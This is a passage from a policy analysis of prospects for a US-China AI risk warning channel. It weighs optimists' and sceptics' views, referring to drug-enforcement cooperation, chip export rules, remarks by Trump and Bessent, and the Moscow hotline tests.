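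### The case for optimism and the case against

Optimists point to the two countries' shared interest in stopping criminals and terrorists. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy argues that neither country benefits if small groups gain biological capabilities that once belonged to advanced state laboratories. Police cooperation on drugs offers some encouragement because, according to China's September statement, joint work on new drugs and the chemicals used to make them has helped solve several cases and led to dozens of arrests in the two countries. Neither government wants the drug dealers to succeed. Helping each other trace someone who uses AI to seek a pathogen would be similar, but would require sharing more sensitive information.

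They also value regular talks. Officials who have discussed small incidents know whom to call about a large one, and can tell an unusual silence from a normal delay. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could support later ones. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with narrow technical problems and keeping export controls out of the talks. If both governments respected that separation, a dispute over chips would not block a warning about a threat to a hospital.

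Sceptics doubt that they would. The Commerce Department released its rule on renting advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. The day after the meeting, Bessent said that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Trump as saying, "Whoever wins SI wins". Leaders who believe this will be reluctant to share anything that might help the other side catch up.

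Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He believes China has little reason to accept limits because it is behind but close enough to think it can catch up. Chan also thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

The agreement also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. "As long as you and I are in charge", Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, and an analyst told CNA that this left Trump less able to deliver on his promises. The trade truce that supports the current calm runs only until 10 January 2027.

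A warning channel does not require the two countries to accept limits, though the sceptics are right that they have accepted none. Washington and Moscow opened theirs while both were building more missiles. The chip rule is also weaker evidence against the channel than it seems, because objections from China's ministries did not stop Xi from meeting Trump. China's record of unanswered calls is more worrying, because the channel depends on calls being answered. The two governments could learn something about whether they would be, with little effort, by copying the hourly tests on the Moscow line. An unanswered test message on a quiet day would reveal a problem while there was still time to fix it.
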